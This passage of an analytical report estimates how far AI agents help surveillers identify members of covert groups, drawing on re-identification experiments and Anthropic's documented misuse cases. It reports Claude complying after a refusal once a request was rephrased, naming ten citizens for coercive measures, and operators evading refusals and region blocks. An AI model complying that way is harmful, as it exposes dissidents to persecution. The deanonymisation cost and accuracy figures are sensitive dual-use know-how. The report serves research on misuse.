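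They compared this system with a method that Narayanan and Shmatikov used in 2008 to match anonymous Netflix film ratings to public profiles on the film website IMDb. The 2008 method scores two profiles by the attributes they share and gives rare attributes more weight, so a small employer counts for more than a popular programming language. The table shows the share of people each version found at two levels of precision.

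| Method | Recall at 90% precision | Recall at 99% precision |
|---|---|---|
| Older matching method | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Search for similar profiles | 26.3% | 4.4% |
| Search, then brief reasoning about the top 100 | 55.0% | 36.0% |
| Search, then longer reasoning about the top 100 | 54.2% | 45.1% |

Search alone produces a good shortlist but is poor at picking the right person from it with confidence. Adding reasoning doubles recall at 90% precision and multiplies it by ten at 99%. Longer reasoning helps only at the strictest precision level. A surveiller who wants very few false names therefore gains the most from a capable model, while one who tolerates errors could use a cheaper model.

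The older method's 0.1% makes the improvement look larger than it may be. Narayanan and Shmatikov designed the method for film ratings, and the adapted version reduced each career to attributes from a list of 332. It also relied on AI, because a language model had to extract those attributes from the Hacker News posts. Nobody investigating a person by hand would work this way. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap on the Netflix ratings themselves. With the least information available, AI agents identified 79.2% of people and a classical matching method identified 56.0%. The two results suggest that agents add a moderate amount when the data is already in tables, and a great deal when it is ordinary writing, as captured chats mostly are.

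The task gets harder only gradually as the pool of candidates grows. With reasoning, recall at 90% precision was 68% among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. Recall fell by about nine percentage points with each tenfold increase in the pool, and Lermen and colleagues project that it would be about 45% with a million accounts.

How much a person has written matters more. In another test, researchers split the posts of 9,781 Reddit users who discussed films in several communities into two profiles per person, divided by community. The system then had to match the profiles using only opinions about films. At 90% precision, it matched 3.1% of the people who had mentioned just one film in both profiles and 48.1% of those who had mentioned ten or more. Of the 20 aliases on the arrested woman's phone in the earlier example, those who write every day would be at far greater risk of being identified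 than those who only read.

A new alias may offer little protection to someone who keeps writing in the same way about the same things. Lermen and colleagues split the comment histories of 5,000 Reddit users into an earlier and a later profile, at least a year apart, and added 5,000 later profiles of other people as distractors. Their full method matched a third of the users to their later profiles at 99% precision, while the older approach matched almost none. The same ability could help a surveiller notice that several aliases belong to one person, such as Ethel Moorhead or one of the Hong Kong administrators who ran groups through different accounts.

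### People who are trying to hide

People who link their Hacker News account to LinkedIn are not hiding, and they may have written more freely than someone who was. Lermen and colleagues say that their edited profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. The two halves of each Reddit account they split are also probably more alike than a person's public and secret accounts. Some of the posts may have been in the models' training data. Longer reasoning improved the results, which suggests that memorization alone does not explain them, but the researchers cannot rule out that memorization helped.

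They accept that recall may be overstated for these reasons, but argue that wrong guesses should be no more common on ordinary profiles than on the ones they tested. Even if they are right, precision could fall because there would be fewer correct guesses. The web-searching agent named the wrong person for 7.4% of the Hacker News profiles. If it kept making wrong guesses at that rate but correctly identified only 10% of more careful users, its precision would drop from 90% to 57%. Precision would fall less at stricter settings. When set to 99% precision, the LinkedIn system made wrong guesses for about 0.5% of profiles. At that rate, its precision would stay above 90% even if recall fell from 45% to 5%.

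Some members of a covert group will have no public profile to find. Lermen and colleagues examined this problem with their split Reddit accounts, adding 5,000 profiles that had no match anywhere in the data. The earlier base-rate formula for precision then needs one more term, because the system can also name the wrong person for a profile that does have a match:

precision = πr / (πr + πm + (1 − π)f)

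Here r is again recall, π is the share of profiles that have a match, m is the share of matchable profiles that get the wrong name, and f is the share of unmatchable profiles that get any name. They report that the system could still find at least 9% of the matchable people at 90% precision when only one profile in 10,000 had a match.

A sample of 5,000 unmatchable profiles is too small to establish that result. Because matches are so rare, 90% precision requires a false-match rate, f, of about one in a million. A single false match among the 5,000 would make f one in 5,000 and reduce precision to about 4%. The reported figure must therefore come from a setting at which the system made no false matches in the sample, but that outcome is likely whether the true rate is one in a million or one in 10,000.

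Older evidence also shows that good redaction can work. Nyffenegger and colleagues (2024) found that language models identified many people from anonymised Wikipedia text but struggled with anonymised court decisions. Those models are now well out of date, and the late-2025 models that Lermen and colleagues used are also dated, though less so. Longer reasoning improved the late-2025 models' results, so newer models would probably identify more people.

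The price of an agent's matching attempt has been measured, but the saving compared with a human is inferred, because no one timed the human baseline. Recall and cost per correct name are unknown for people who are actively hiding. If each attempt cost $4 and the agent found only one careful person in 20, each correct name would cost $80.

### Choosing whom to pursue next

The simplest way to continue from a seed is to investigate all of that person's contacts, then all of theirs. As with the three-hop phone sweeps, the number of people grows exponentially. Hayes (2006) notes in *Connecting the Dots* that it grows even faster if the suspect has ever ordered a pizza, since the pizzeria links the suspect to its other customers. Analysts get far more people than they can monitor. They also reach well-connected people first, which can make a network seem to have a central core when it has none.

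Cheaper labour could take such a search further. Suppose each person has 25 contacts whom nobody has looked at yet. Assessing each contact takes an investigator an hour and costs $50, while an agent does it for the $1 to $4 that Lermen and colleagues paid per profile.

| Hops from the seed | People to assess | Cost by hand | Cost with agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25 | $1,250 | $25 to $100 |
| 2 | 625 | $31,250 | $625 to $2,500 |
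| 3 | 15,625 | $781,250 | $15,625 to $62,500 |

With $70,000, the surveiller could complete two hops by hand or three with agents, so cutting the cost by a factor of 12 to 50 adds only about one hop. The one-hour figure is an assumption, and judging whether a contact belongs to a covert group may be harder than naming an anonymous writer. But whatever the exact prices, the number of contacts grows exponentially with each hop, which quickly offsets any fixed saving per contact. Overlapping contacts would slow that growth and let agents go further.

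Following only the significant contacts would be better, but Hayes argues that these are hard to identify, even though links are easy to find. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the analyst Valdis Krebs showed that all 19 hijackers were within two links of two men already under suspicion in January 2000. Hayes points out that thousands of other people would also have been linked to those two men.

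Computers could already search the structure of very large networks in the 1990s. James Abello and colleagues at AT&T searched more than 170 million calls from a single day for groups of phone numbers that had all been in contact with one another, and found 14,000 groups of 30. Calculating who has the most ties or belongs to the tightest group took little effort long before AI agents, and agents cannot reduce that effort by much. Deciding which of the 14,000 groups, if any, deserved an investigator's time was the laborious part.

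An agent that reads messages might recognise the pizzeria and set it aside. It could also estimate how serious a group's activities are. This mattered in the EncroChat case, where investigators gave priority to the groups that did the most harm, according to the National Crime Agency. These uses look sensible, but so did Danezis and Wittneben's two rules for choosing targets, which did worse than counting messages. It is unknown whether AI agents choose targets better than existing methods, and at what cost.

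### Checking the names

Lermen and colleagues could count the agent's errors on Hacker News because they already knew the users' identities. Someone using the agent for surveillance would have received 251 names without knowing which 25 were wrong. In the interview test, the researchers didn't know the identities either, so a person had to compare each proposed scientist with the transcript, and found contradictions for two of the 11.

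Having an investigator check the names quickly becomes the largest expense. At half an hour per name and $50 an hour, checking all 251 names would cost $6,275. The agent's attempts on all 338 profiles would cost between $338 and $1,352, so checking would make up more than 80% of the total, and the total would stay high as long as a person had to do the checking.

A language model can do some of the checking. The LinkedIn system used a cheaper model to pick a candidate and a stronger one to check the match, which helped it reach 99% precision. But both models relied on the same two profiles, so the second model's check was not independent.

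Independent evidence usually has to come from another source, and obtaining it can require legal authority. The Metropolitan Police tied one EncroChat phone to its owner because it had travelled from London to Cardiff with a phone registered in the owner's name, and both had connected to the same cell towers at the same times. A court later convicted the owner of conspiracy to murder. An AI agent could compare two sets of location records in seconds, but police would first have to get them from the phone company.

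Going from names to convictions takes longer still. About three years after the hack, the Metropolitan Police had arrested 950 people and secured convictions against 750. The work needed for final verification has probably fallen less than the work needed for matching. How much less is unknown, because no published account of EncroChat separates the hours spent proving identity from those spent on searches, interviews and court hearings.

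Surveillers also choose how much checking to do, and one who mainly wants to intimidate people may skip it. In the Hacker News example, skipping it would save $6,275 and leave 25 profiles attached to the wrong people.

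## What do documented surveillance operations show?

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the most detailed public evidence of whether surveillers use AI agents, and for what. Experiments cannot provide this evidence because they measure what an agent achieves on a test set. Anthropic can see how people use its Claude models, and the report's surveillance chapter describes ten cases it disrupted between January and July 2026. The operators included Chinese and Iranian security bodies, a commercial vendor and a consultant in Mali. In three of the cases, the operators mapped relationships between people.

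### Cases that mapped relationships

An operation in Syria came closest to a full reconstruction. Its targets were Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority from the Chinese region of Xinjiang, who had joined units of the new Syrian army that China designates as terrorist. The operator, who worked in Chinese, had used tools other than Claude to collect messages from more than 100 WhatsApp groups and dozens of Telegram channels. According to Anthropic, the operator then used Claude to turn the messages into structured records, link accounts on different platforms to the same person, and map networks. Claude also identified people who might be open to pressure, for example because they were short of money or still had family in Xinjiang.

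The operator tried to recruit people who might have access to the armed units, offering to pay them for information. An informant would have given the operator a new way into the network. The operator didn't know Arabic, so Claude drafted messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies as they arrived. A person directed the work throughout. Anthropic does not report whether anyone agreed to inform.

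Another case resembles the earlier example of the arrested woman's phone. An Iran-linked operator had an export of a private Telegram group with 244 members and built software to analyse it on the day of the export, before the members had much time to react to a leak. The analysis covered the members' social network. Treating every pair of members as tied would have given 29,646 ties and no useful information, so the software presumably used more specific evidence, such as who replied to whom. Anthropic does not say who the members were, how the operator got the export, or what the analysis found.

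The remaining case involved two units that Anthropic links with high confidence to Iran's paramilitary and domestic security agencies. One ran a social-network analysis on 155,216 tweets and named 39 opposition and diaspora accounts. The analysis helped the unit choose whom to watch, but it is weak evidence that the method can find hidden people, because some of the 39 may have been well-known public accounts. The other unit used Claude to write software for matching phone numbers and messaging accounts to real identities. Both units fed a central system that kept files on individuals, including their national ID, beliefs, criminal record and social media accounts.

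A case from the report's chapter on influence operations shows how a surveiller might reach a member's contacts without arresting anybody. Anthropic linked the operation to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, an exiled opposition group. The operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 of an activist's Telegram posts, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts, who apparently did not know that an AI was involved. The network then analysed about 52,000 archived messages from such conversations to build psychological profiles of dozens of people in Iran. In the earlier models' terms, the activist was a seed whose contacts kept talking to the surveiller. The operators wanted to spread the group's message, but a security service could use the same approach to find the activist's associates.

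### How much the model did alone

The table fits Anthropic's descriptions to the five steps of reconstruction, which Anthropic itself does not use. The "leads" column includes cases in which the operator profiled people whose names were already known.

| Target | Operator | Steps served | Division of work | Ties mapped? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uyghurs in Syria | Probably a contractor for Chinese state security | Leads, matching, choosing targets, new access | Operator directed Claude | Yes |
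| Iranians at home and abroad | Two units linked to Iranian security agencies | Access, matching, choosing targets | Claude wrote software and analysed posts | Yes |
| Private Telegram group | Iran-linked operator | Leads | Operator built analysis software | Yes |
| Religious leaders and communities in Asia | Chinese government-aligned unit | Leads | One operator ran four streams of reports from templates | Not reported |
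| Chinese petitioners and overseas activists | Chinese local police and state security, and someone from a police academy | Leads, choosing targets | Ranged from single requests to an automated daily process | Not reported |
| Dissidents and foreign media | Probably a contractor for Chinese government clients | Leads | Automated, with little human involvement | Not reported |
| Social media users in Iran and the Gulf | S2T, a surveillance vendor, or someone acting for it | Leads | Claude classified posts in batches of about 25 | Not reported |
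| Mobile phone users in Mali | Consultant working with state intelligence | Access, matching, choosing targets | Claude wrote software that runs with a local model | Inferred secret meetings |
| Israelis and the Jewish diaspora | Iran-linked operator | Leads | Automated profiling from an existing list | Not reported |
| People in Iran | Iranian operator | Access | Claude wrote and tested spyware | Not reported |

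The most automated work was routine reporting. The contractor monitoring dissidents and foreign media had a system that processed 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day, scored them for political sensitivity and produced briefings for officials. A Chinese municipal cyber police unit used Claude to collect posts, query a government surveillance database and write daily reports. Such systems can add names to a watchlist every day, but they mostly follow people and topics the authorities already care about. Anthropic describes no case in which an agent started from one seed and worked through all five steps by itself.

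Verification hardly appears in any of these cases. The system that S2T or its associate was building gave a confidence rating for each person's location, demographic group and politics, but the ratings came from the same posts as the conclusions. In another case, Claude refused to produce a weekly report on suppressing unrest, but complied when the user rephrased the request and produced guidance naming ten private citizens for measures such as coercive questioning and close monitoring. Anthropic mentions no independent check on whether the ten had done what the authorities suspected.

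The system with the widest reach covers roughly 25 million SIM cards on all three of Mali's mobile networks. A consultant, probably based in Bamako, used Claude to write most of its software. The platform can recognise the same voice on different SIM cards, infer secret meetings and match people to the national biometric register. A language model on local computers writes a dossier on any phone number an officer enters. When Anthropic banned the consultant's account, the consultant lost an engineering tool, but the platform kept working because it did not need Claude to run.

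At the error rates in the earlier base-rate example, a search on that scale would mostly flag people outside covert groups. If 1,000 of the SIM cards belonged to members, fewer than 4% of the flagged cards would be theirs. Nobody outside the Malian authorities knows the platform's real error rates.

### What Anthropic saw and what it inferred

A provider can see users' requests, the files they upload and the model's output, but it has to infer who the users are. Anthropic has low confidence that the operator in the Syrian case was a contractor for Chinese state security rather than the agency itself, and medium confidence that a contractor ran the media-monitoring operation. In the religious affairs case, the evidence included one user's statement that they were an information security officer for the Chinese state.

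The provider also rarely sees what happens after the user leaves the chat. S2T's platform was still at the pilot stage, with more than 255 fake social media accounts apparently ready for later use. In 2023 the journalism network Forbidden Stories described a brochure in which S2T offered to infiltrate private chat groups with fake accounts, collect their member lists and break into members' devices. The brochure matches what Anthropic saw of the platform, which supports the identification of S2T. But Anthropic could not confirm the later stages and found no evidence that they were used against real people before the ban. The figure of 6,388 people profiled in a single year is also the Iranian organisation's own claim, and the organisation did not specify how many of the profiles involved Claude.

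*How Generative AI is Scaling Transnational Repression*, by Pundyk, Anstis and Michaelsen (2026) of Citizen Lab, examines the cases that involved people living abroad. A summary of their commentary, *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* (2026), reports that they see AI replacing some of the language skills, analysts and engineers that digital repression used to require. They also warn that the results can support physical surveillance, coercion and the recruitment of informants, but note that nothing in the cases shows the reconnaissance led to physical attacks. They draw on earlier interviews with people targeted by governments abroad, but every case they discuss comes from Anthropic, so their agreement with the company is not independent confirmation.

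Some other published cases concern people the authorities had already identified. Chinascope, summarising a February 2026 news report, describes Chinese operatives who forged US county court documents in a failed attempt to get a social media company to close a dissident's account. The same operatives or others like them used AI to produce false death reports and defamatory messages about dissidents. This is evidence of what can happen to people after they are identified, but it adds little about how surveillers identify them.

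### Why the cases cannot measure uplift

Anthropic defines uplift as how much more harm an operator caused with AI than without it, and looks at speed, scale and depth. The surveillance chapter comes closest to a before-and-after comparison in the case of the Chinese religious affairs unit. Its introduction describes a single office using an AI assistant to produce thousands of investigations a month, work that once took many teams of analysts. The detailed account of the case doesn't include the earlier headcount or output, or any measure of quality. If ten people now produced as many dossiers as 100 did before, output per person would have risen tenfold, but the real gain would be smaller if the new dossiers were also shorter and contained more mistakes.

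Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said AI is making state surveillance cheaper and more efficient rather than fundamentally changing whom governments target, according to Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026). He added that individual officials and contractors can now automate work that once required teams. Klein has access to the evidence, and his judgment is consistent with the low prices in the experiments described earlier. But neither his remarks nor the case studies include the cost per profile or the share of identifications that were correct.

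Some operators used VPNs to get around Anthropic's regional restrictions, and others rephrased or split up requests after refusals. This persistence is indirect evidence that Claude was useful to them, since they would probably not have bothered if an equally good tool had been easy to get. However, Claude may have saved them only a little time, and the Malian platform and a Chinese defence researcher's self-hosted model show that some operators had alternatives. Axios also points out that none of the surveillance cases involved Anthropic's most powerful models, so restricting access to those models alone would not have prevented them.

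The ten cases are weak evidence of how common such operations are. They would imply about 20 surveillance operations on Anthropic's service if the company detected half of them, and about 1,000 if it detected 1%. The true number could be higher still, because the company published only the most notable and novel cases. The sample also favours careless operators, who are easier to catch, and excludes anyone who works entirely with a local model.

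Other companies' records might fill some of the gaps. *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies*, by the Citizen Lab researchers, suggests that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI may face similar operations, but that nobody can compare them without standardised reporting. A provider also has an interest in appearing vigilant, though Anthropic's report does include embarrassing failures, such as a case in which Claude assisted a surveillance operation over many sessions without any intervention.

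### The case for lawful use

Police can have good reasons to want the same abilities. In the EncroChat case, an agent might have found threats to life sooner than a keyword search did, and might have helped clear innocent people.

Whether a use is legitimate often depends on the target, not the technique. Many governments would regard recruiting informants close to a hostile armed group as ordinary intelligence work, but a model that helps with this can help monitor or silence journalists too. The operator in the Syrian case also monitored Uyghur journalists abroad and planned to get their accounts removed through coordinated mass complaints.

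Defenders of lawful use can point to its safeguards. French investigators needed a court's approval for the tool they used against EncroChat, and prosecutors in Britain had to prove who had used a phone before they could convict its owner. A warrant limits whose data the police can collect. A trial tests whether they have the right person, but it doesn't protect someone whom police watch for years and never charge.

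The Pentagon and Anthropic have disagreed over whether an AI company should set its own limits on how the US government uses its AI. Anthropic's earlier contract had banned using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon wanted those restrictions removed. In May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to use their AI on classified networks for "lawful operational use", according to beSpacific's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole*. One argument for the Pentagon's position is that legislatures and courts, not software companies, should decide what the state may do. Platformer objects that the law places few constraints on AI systems, so a promise to act lawfully may rule out very little.

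Platformer also cites a lawsuit that three large labour unions filed in October 2025 against the US Departments of State and Homeland Security. The unions allege that the government used AI tools for mass surveillance of people based on their views. The allegation concerns monitoring opinions, which is a different task from reconstructing a hidden network.

People outside the agency also need a way to learn about abuses. Google and Apple warn their users about attacks by governments, but people profiled with an AI model may never have used its developer's products. The Citizen Lab's *Generative AI in transnational repression cases and the response from AI companies* therefore recommends that AI companies warn affected communities in languages and formats they understand. Such warnings could also alert a criminal group under lawful investigation, so a company would need to decide which operations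 to disclose and when.

Legal limits on surveillance offer little protection if the people conducting it can turn them off. Malian law requires a court order for the disclosure of certain surveillance records. Yet Anthropic found that the consultant had removed the warrant requirement from the part of the platform that writes dossiers, at the operator's request, and set it to keep data indefinitely.

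## How large is the uplift when the pieces are combined?

An agent's uplift can mean the money it saves or the extra network members it finds, and the two can differ widely for the same agent.

### Two definitions

The cost ratio compares what a surveiller pays for results of the same quality:

U_cost = C₀(P, R) / C₁(P, R)

C₀(P, R) is the cost of reaching precision P and recall R without an agent, and C₁(P, R) is the cost with one. If C₀/C₁ is 10, the surveiller gets an equally good list for a tenth of the money.

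The gain in reach compares what the same budget buys:

U_reach = M₁(B) − M₀(B)

M₀(B) is the number of members the surveiller correctly identifies on a budget of B without an agent, and M₁(B) is the number with an agent.

The definitions give different answers when the surveiller isn't limited by money. If a phone contains 40 leads and the police can already afford to investigate all of them, an agent may save them a lot of money without finding anyone new.

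Agents can also find more people at a higher cost. In the film-rating test by Ko and colleagues, agents beat an older matching method by 23 percentage points, which on 40 leads would mean finding about nine more people. The older method costs almost nothing to run, so the agents would be more expensive. But no amount of money spent on the older method would have found those nine people, so there is no cost ratio to calculate at the agents' level of recall.

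### A phone with 40 leads

Suppose police seize a phone with 40 leads on it. The table lists the inputs to a rough estimate of the cost ratio.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Leads on the phone | 40 | Assumed |
| Investigator's time per lead, including checks | 3 hours | Assumed |
| Investigator's cost per hour | $50 | Estimate for US federal agents, assumed to apply here |
| Agent's price per lead | $2.50 | Middle of the range that Lermen and colleagues paid |
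| Leads the agent names correctly | 67% | Hacker News test, assumed to apply here |
| Leads the agent names wrongly | 7% | Hacker News test, assumed to apply here |
| Cost of checking a name | $25 | Assumed, half an hour's work |
| Investigator's result | The same 27 people, no errors | Assumed for simplicity |

An investigator who spends three hours on each lead costs $6,000 in total, while the agent costs $100, or one-sixtieth as much. At the Hacker News rates, the agent names about 30 people, 27 of them correctly, and gives no answer for the other ten leads. Checking all 30 names costs another $750. If the checks catch every mistake, the surveiller has the same 27 names as the investigator for $850, about one-seventh of what the investigator costs.

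Even if the agent cost nothing, the ratio would rise only to 8, because the checks make up almost 90% of the cost. In the next table, one assumption changes at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's price per lead | $4 to $1 | 6.6 to 7.6 |
| Investigator's time per lead | 1 to 8 hours | 2.4 to 19 |
| Time to check a name | 2 hours to 6 minutes | 1.9 to 24 |

The two estimates of human time affect the result far more than the agent's price, and they are the least certain inputs. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on investigations that use public information, found no paper on AI agents that had empirically tested human oversight. The half hour per check is therefore a guess. The saving would pass Bankston and Soltani's tenfold mark only if each check took 20 minutes or less.

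The assumption that the investigator finds the same 27 people favours the agent. If the investigator could name all 40, the surveiller would have to pay a person $150 for each of the 13 leads that the agent missed or got wrong. The total would rise to $2,800 and the ratio would fall to about 2.

*How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) also reports a large price difference for ordinary office work. People charged $24.79 per task on average, while two versions of an agent did the same tasks for $0.94 and $2.39, making the agents 10 to 26 times cheaper. Like the 60-fold figure before the checks, this range compares prices for work of unequal quality.

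An agent also saves time. *AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tested 15 language model configurations on 822 artificial interviews, each based on public information about a real person. The five most accurate averaged between 41 and 258 seconds per interview. At 258 seconds per lead, an agent would get through 40 leads in under three hours, and one person could check the 30 names in about two working days. The investigator working alone would need three weeks, which would give the rest of the group far longer to notice the arrest.

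The gain in reach depends on the surveiller's budget and the number of phones it has. With $6,000 and one phone, the police find 27 people with or without the agent. Without the agent, a private actor with $850 could pay an investigator to look at five or six leads and would identify about four people, so the agent adds 23. If the police have seven such phones with no overlap between them, their $6,000 covers all seven with the agent but only one without it, so the agent adds 162 people. The cost ratio is about 7 in all three cases.

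### When better identification sets off a chain

An agent could also help a surveiller to get from one captured member to the next. Let a be the chance that the surveiller gets access to a contact's phone or account once the contact has been identified, and q the chance of identifying the contact in the first place. The onward-capture probability is then

τ = a × q

Suppose an agent doubles q from 0.4 to 0.8. These values are assumptions, but a doubling is plausible. Wen and Li found that on 143 of the artificial interviews, GPT-4.1 Mini (April 2025) identified 42% of the people and GPT-5.6 Terra (July 2026) identified 95%. They chose interviews that at least one model had already solved, which raises both percentages.

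If ties are random and members have an average of four each, the expected size of a chain is 1/(1 − 4τ), counting the first member. The effect of better identification on chain size depends heavily on a. With a at 0.3, doubling q raises τ from 0.12 to 0.24 and the expected chain from 1.9 people to 25. With a at 0.1, doubling q raises τ from 0.04 to 0.08 and the expected chain from 1.2 people to 1.5.

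The larger effect is plausible for two of the real networks that Gutfraind studied, the 9/11 and Madrid networks. An increase from 0.12 to 0.24 would have taken both past the point where they began to deteriorate.

But the figure of 25 depends on how the ties are arranged. The table applies Newman's formula to three large networks that all average four ties per member.

| Arrangement of ties | Chain when a = 0.1 | Chain when a = 0.3 |
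|---|---|---|
| Random | 1.2 to 1.5 | 1.9 to 25 |
| Exactly four each | 1.2 to 1.4 | 1.8 to 4.4 |
| 10% of members have 22 ties, the rest have two | 1.3 to 9 | Past the threshold even before q doubles |

In a network with hubs, the agent makes a large difference even when access is poor. The same network was already in danger without an agent when access is good.

Group size also matters, because a chain in a small group soon runs out of new members. In a group of 100 with random ties, the average over all possible chain sizes is about 7 people when τ is 0.24. The agent would then add about five captures instead of 23.

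Chains also vary widely around the average. Ben-Naim and Krapivsky (2012), in *Scaling Behavior of Threshold Epidemics*, show that most outbreaks near the threshold are small, though very large ones are fairly likely. At a τ of 0.24, more than half of chains would end with one or two people. A surveiller who tried an agent on two or three cases could easily see no benefit or a very large one.

An agent can also identify members who are never captured. When a is 0.1, doubling q raises the expected number of people identified, including the first, from 2.9 to 5.7. The number is still small, but it gives a government almost twice as many people to question or watch.

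### Members who leave few traces

Both estimates use success rates measured on people who were not hiding, and members of a covert group probably leave less for an agent to find. Wen and Li's results suggest how much this could matter. The best models named 47% to 48% of the people described in their artificial interviews, who had introduced themselves to the public on Reddit and included journalists, filmmakers and company founders. Wen and Li also ran agents on all 1,250 real interviews that Anthropic had published with professionals in many fields, and could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%.

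The two tests used different methods as well as different people. A smaller model handled most of the real interviews, and a match counted only if the agent named the same person in at least three of four runs. The interviewees' identities are unknown, so the true success rate could be higher or lower.

At the rates from the real interviews, an agent would confidently name about two people from the 40 leads, and one or two of those names would pass verification. The agent and the checks would cost $150. If the investigator could find no more people than the agent, the cost ratio would rise to 40 because there would be so few names to check, even though the number of members found would fall from 27 to one or two. The cost ratio alone would therefore make the agent look more effective in a case where it misses most of the people.

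Some members would be much more exposed than others. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of the professors in the artificial interviews and 6% of the actors. Wen and Li suggest this is because a professor's employer, field and publications are public and together identify one person, while many actors share the same credits. In a dissident group, an academic might be easy to identify from a few messages while a student or a driver stayed anonymous.

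Three of the models could also name 15% to 28% of the interviewees without searching the web. Someone who has never appeared in the news or published anything has some protection, because the agent has to find them through a search. Search was the weak point for every model. The agents named the right person 91% of the time once that person appeared in the results, but even the best configuration found the right person in only 53% of cases.

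But captured material may contain far more than an interview. A phone can hold years of messages, photographs and numbers, and a state may have a register that links numbers to names, which would make identification easier for everyone. If the register let an investigator resolve a lead in 15 minutes, resolving all 40 leads would cost $500, less than the $850 for the agent and its half-hour checks. Rich data can therefore raise the number of people a surveiller identifies while lowering the agent's share of the credit.

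### False names over several rounds

Even an error rate of three wrong names out of 30 builds up if the surveiller uses each list to produce the next. Suppose that 90% of the names drawn from a real member's contacts are correct, that an outsider's contacts include no members, and that everyone on the list leads to the same number of new names. After k rounds, the share of new names that are correct is 0.9^k.

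| Round | Correct without checks | Correct if checks remove 90% of wrong names |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 99% |
| 3 | 73% | 97% |
| 5 | 59% | 95% |

In this simplified model, a surveiller who skips the checks to keep the 60-fold saving gets a list that is about 40% wrong by the fifth round. Members probably become rarer further from the seed, which would make the later rounds worse. The wrong entries also name real people. Wen and Li found that when the right person appeared in the search results and the agent settled on someone else, it named a specific individual 82% of the time.

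Agents can do part of the filtering. Wen and Li had the models rate their confidence in each name. For six configurations, keeping only the confident answers raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. One of the six, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, proposed 2,087 names for the 822 interviews. At $25 per name, checking only the 15% it rated as confident would cost about $7,800, compared with about $52,000 for checking them all. The filter also discards correct names, and some models' confidence ratings were far too high, so a surveiller would have to test it on known cases before relying on it.

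Another easy way to filter the agent's answers is to run it repeatedly and check whether it names the same person. Of 72 real interviews for which an agent had named an individual, 42 passed this test. The test removes names that came up by chance, but not mistakes the agent makes every time.

The cost of checking also limits how far a search can usefully go. Confirming one member costs about $28 in checks if 90% of the names are correct, and $1,250 if 2% are. Herley's *Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They are From Nigeria?* analyses the same problem for fraudsters, who lose money on every target that yields nothing. As real victims become rarer, the share of them worth pursuing drops sharply. A surveiller who pays for checks is in a similar position, but if a surveiller arrests everybody on the list instead, most of the harm from errors falls on the people arrested.

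False names therefore reduce the uplift much more for careful surveillers than for careless ones. The published tests stop after one round, so it is not known how quickly errors accumulate in a real covert network.

### Groups that adapt

The estimates also assume that members behave as they did before the surveiller had an agent. Members can cancel the gain by making their phones and accounts harder to get into. If q doubles to 0.8 but a falls from 0.3 to 0.15, τ returns to 0.12 and the expected chain returns to 1.9 people.

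Members can use AI as well. *LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) tested several ways of rewriting 53 real interviews whose speakers had been identified by agents. After standard software had removed names and similar details, three different agents could still identify 26 to 40 of the speakers. The paper's own system uses a language model to find details that could identify a person and replace them with vaguer ones. It reduced the number to between zero and seven, and kept 72% to 76% of the information a researcher might want. It also worked with models that people can run on their own computers.

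This is good evidence that AI can protect text that someone rewrites before publishing it, but rewriting can't protect the original messages on a seized phone. Li and colleagues caution that the system offers no guarantee against future models. The results are less encouraging for people who write a great deal. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026) tested whether an AI company could work out who had written anonymous requests to its models, and found that existing rewriting tools made almost no difference. Removing a revealing fact may defeat a web search but still leave enough of a person's habits and interests to link one text to another.

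False details can mislead an agent. When Wen and Li replaced identifying facts in the 143 interviews with plausible false ones, the average success rate fell from 75% to 34%, although less than 1% of the text had changed. The same proportional fall would take q from 0.8 to about 0.36, slightly below its level before the agent. But some of the stronger models detected the contradictions and discounted them as transcription errors. False details would also mislead an investigator, so the agent might keep its advantage. They can also implicate an innocent person.

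Groups can change their structure too. In *The topology of covert conflict*, Nagaraja and Anderson simulated a network of 400 people that lost ten members and recruited ten more in every round. When the opponent removed the best-connected members and the group did not reorganise, its largest connected part shrank by half within three rounds. When threatened members formed cells in which everyone knew everyone, the network held together. The opponent did better by removing people who linked different parts of the network, which split it in two after 14 rounds. An agent that could recognise such people from captured messages might therefore help most against a group that had reorganised well. But the simulated opponent could see every tie from the start, so the study cannot show whether cells make members harder to identify.

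A group may also try to hide its leaders by adding ties among its other members. Dey and Medya (2019), in *Covert Networks: How Hard is It to Hide?*, found that when the surveiller ranks people by how many ties they have, a simple method can hide the leaders with close to the fewest extra ties possible. Hiding them is much harder if the surveiller looks for people in tightly connected groups. The extra ties also make everyone less safe. With random ties and τ at 0.12, raising the average from four ties per person to five increases the expected chain from 1.9 people to 2.5.

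The evidence supports a smaller estimate for disciplined groups that expect to be investigated. It gives less reason to lower the estimate for a new protest movement, whose members may have written freely for months before anyone thought about surveillance.

### The unknown that matters most

Human time, especially the time needed to check a name, is the largest uncertainty in the cost of working through a single phone, and access is the largest uncertainty in how many members a surveiller can reach. The table shows the effect of an agent doubling q from 0.4 to 0.8 in a group of 100 with random ties.

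| Access, a | Expected captures before | Expected captures after | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.9 | About 7 | About 5 |
| 1 | About 40 | About 90 | About 50 |

In the last row, the surveiller can get into the phone or account of everyone they identify. This is an extreme case, but an agency that can read accounts remotely might come close to it. If the surveiller can rarely get in, even perfect identification would not help much. With a at 0.1 and q at 1, the expected chain is still under two people.

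The evidence on access is also the thinnest. For example, Hong Kong's count of devices police opened does not show how often one phone led them to the next. Agents may increase access too, if they make it cheaper to break into accounts. In a large network, doubling q alone, from 0.4 to 0.8, would raise the expected chain from 1.2 people to 1.5. Doubling a as well, from 0.1 to 0.2, would raise it to 2.8.

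## What do AI developers test for now?

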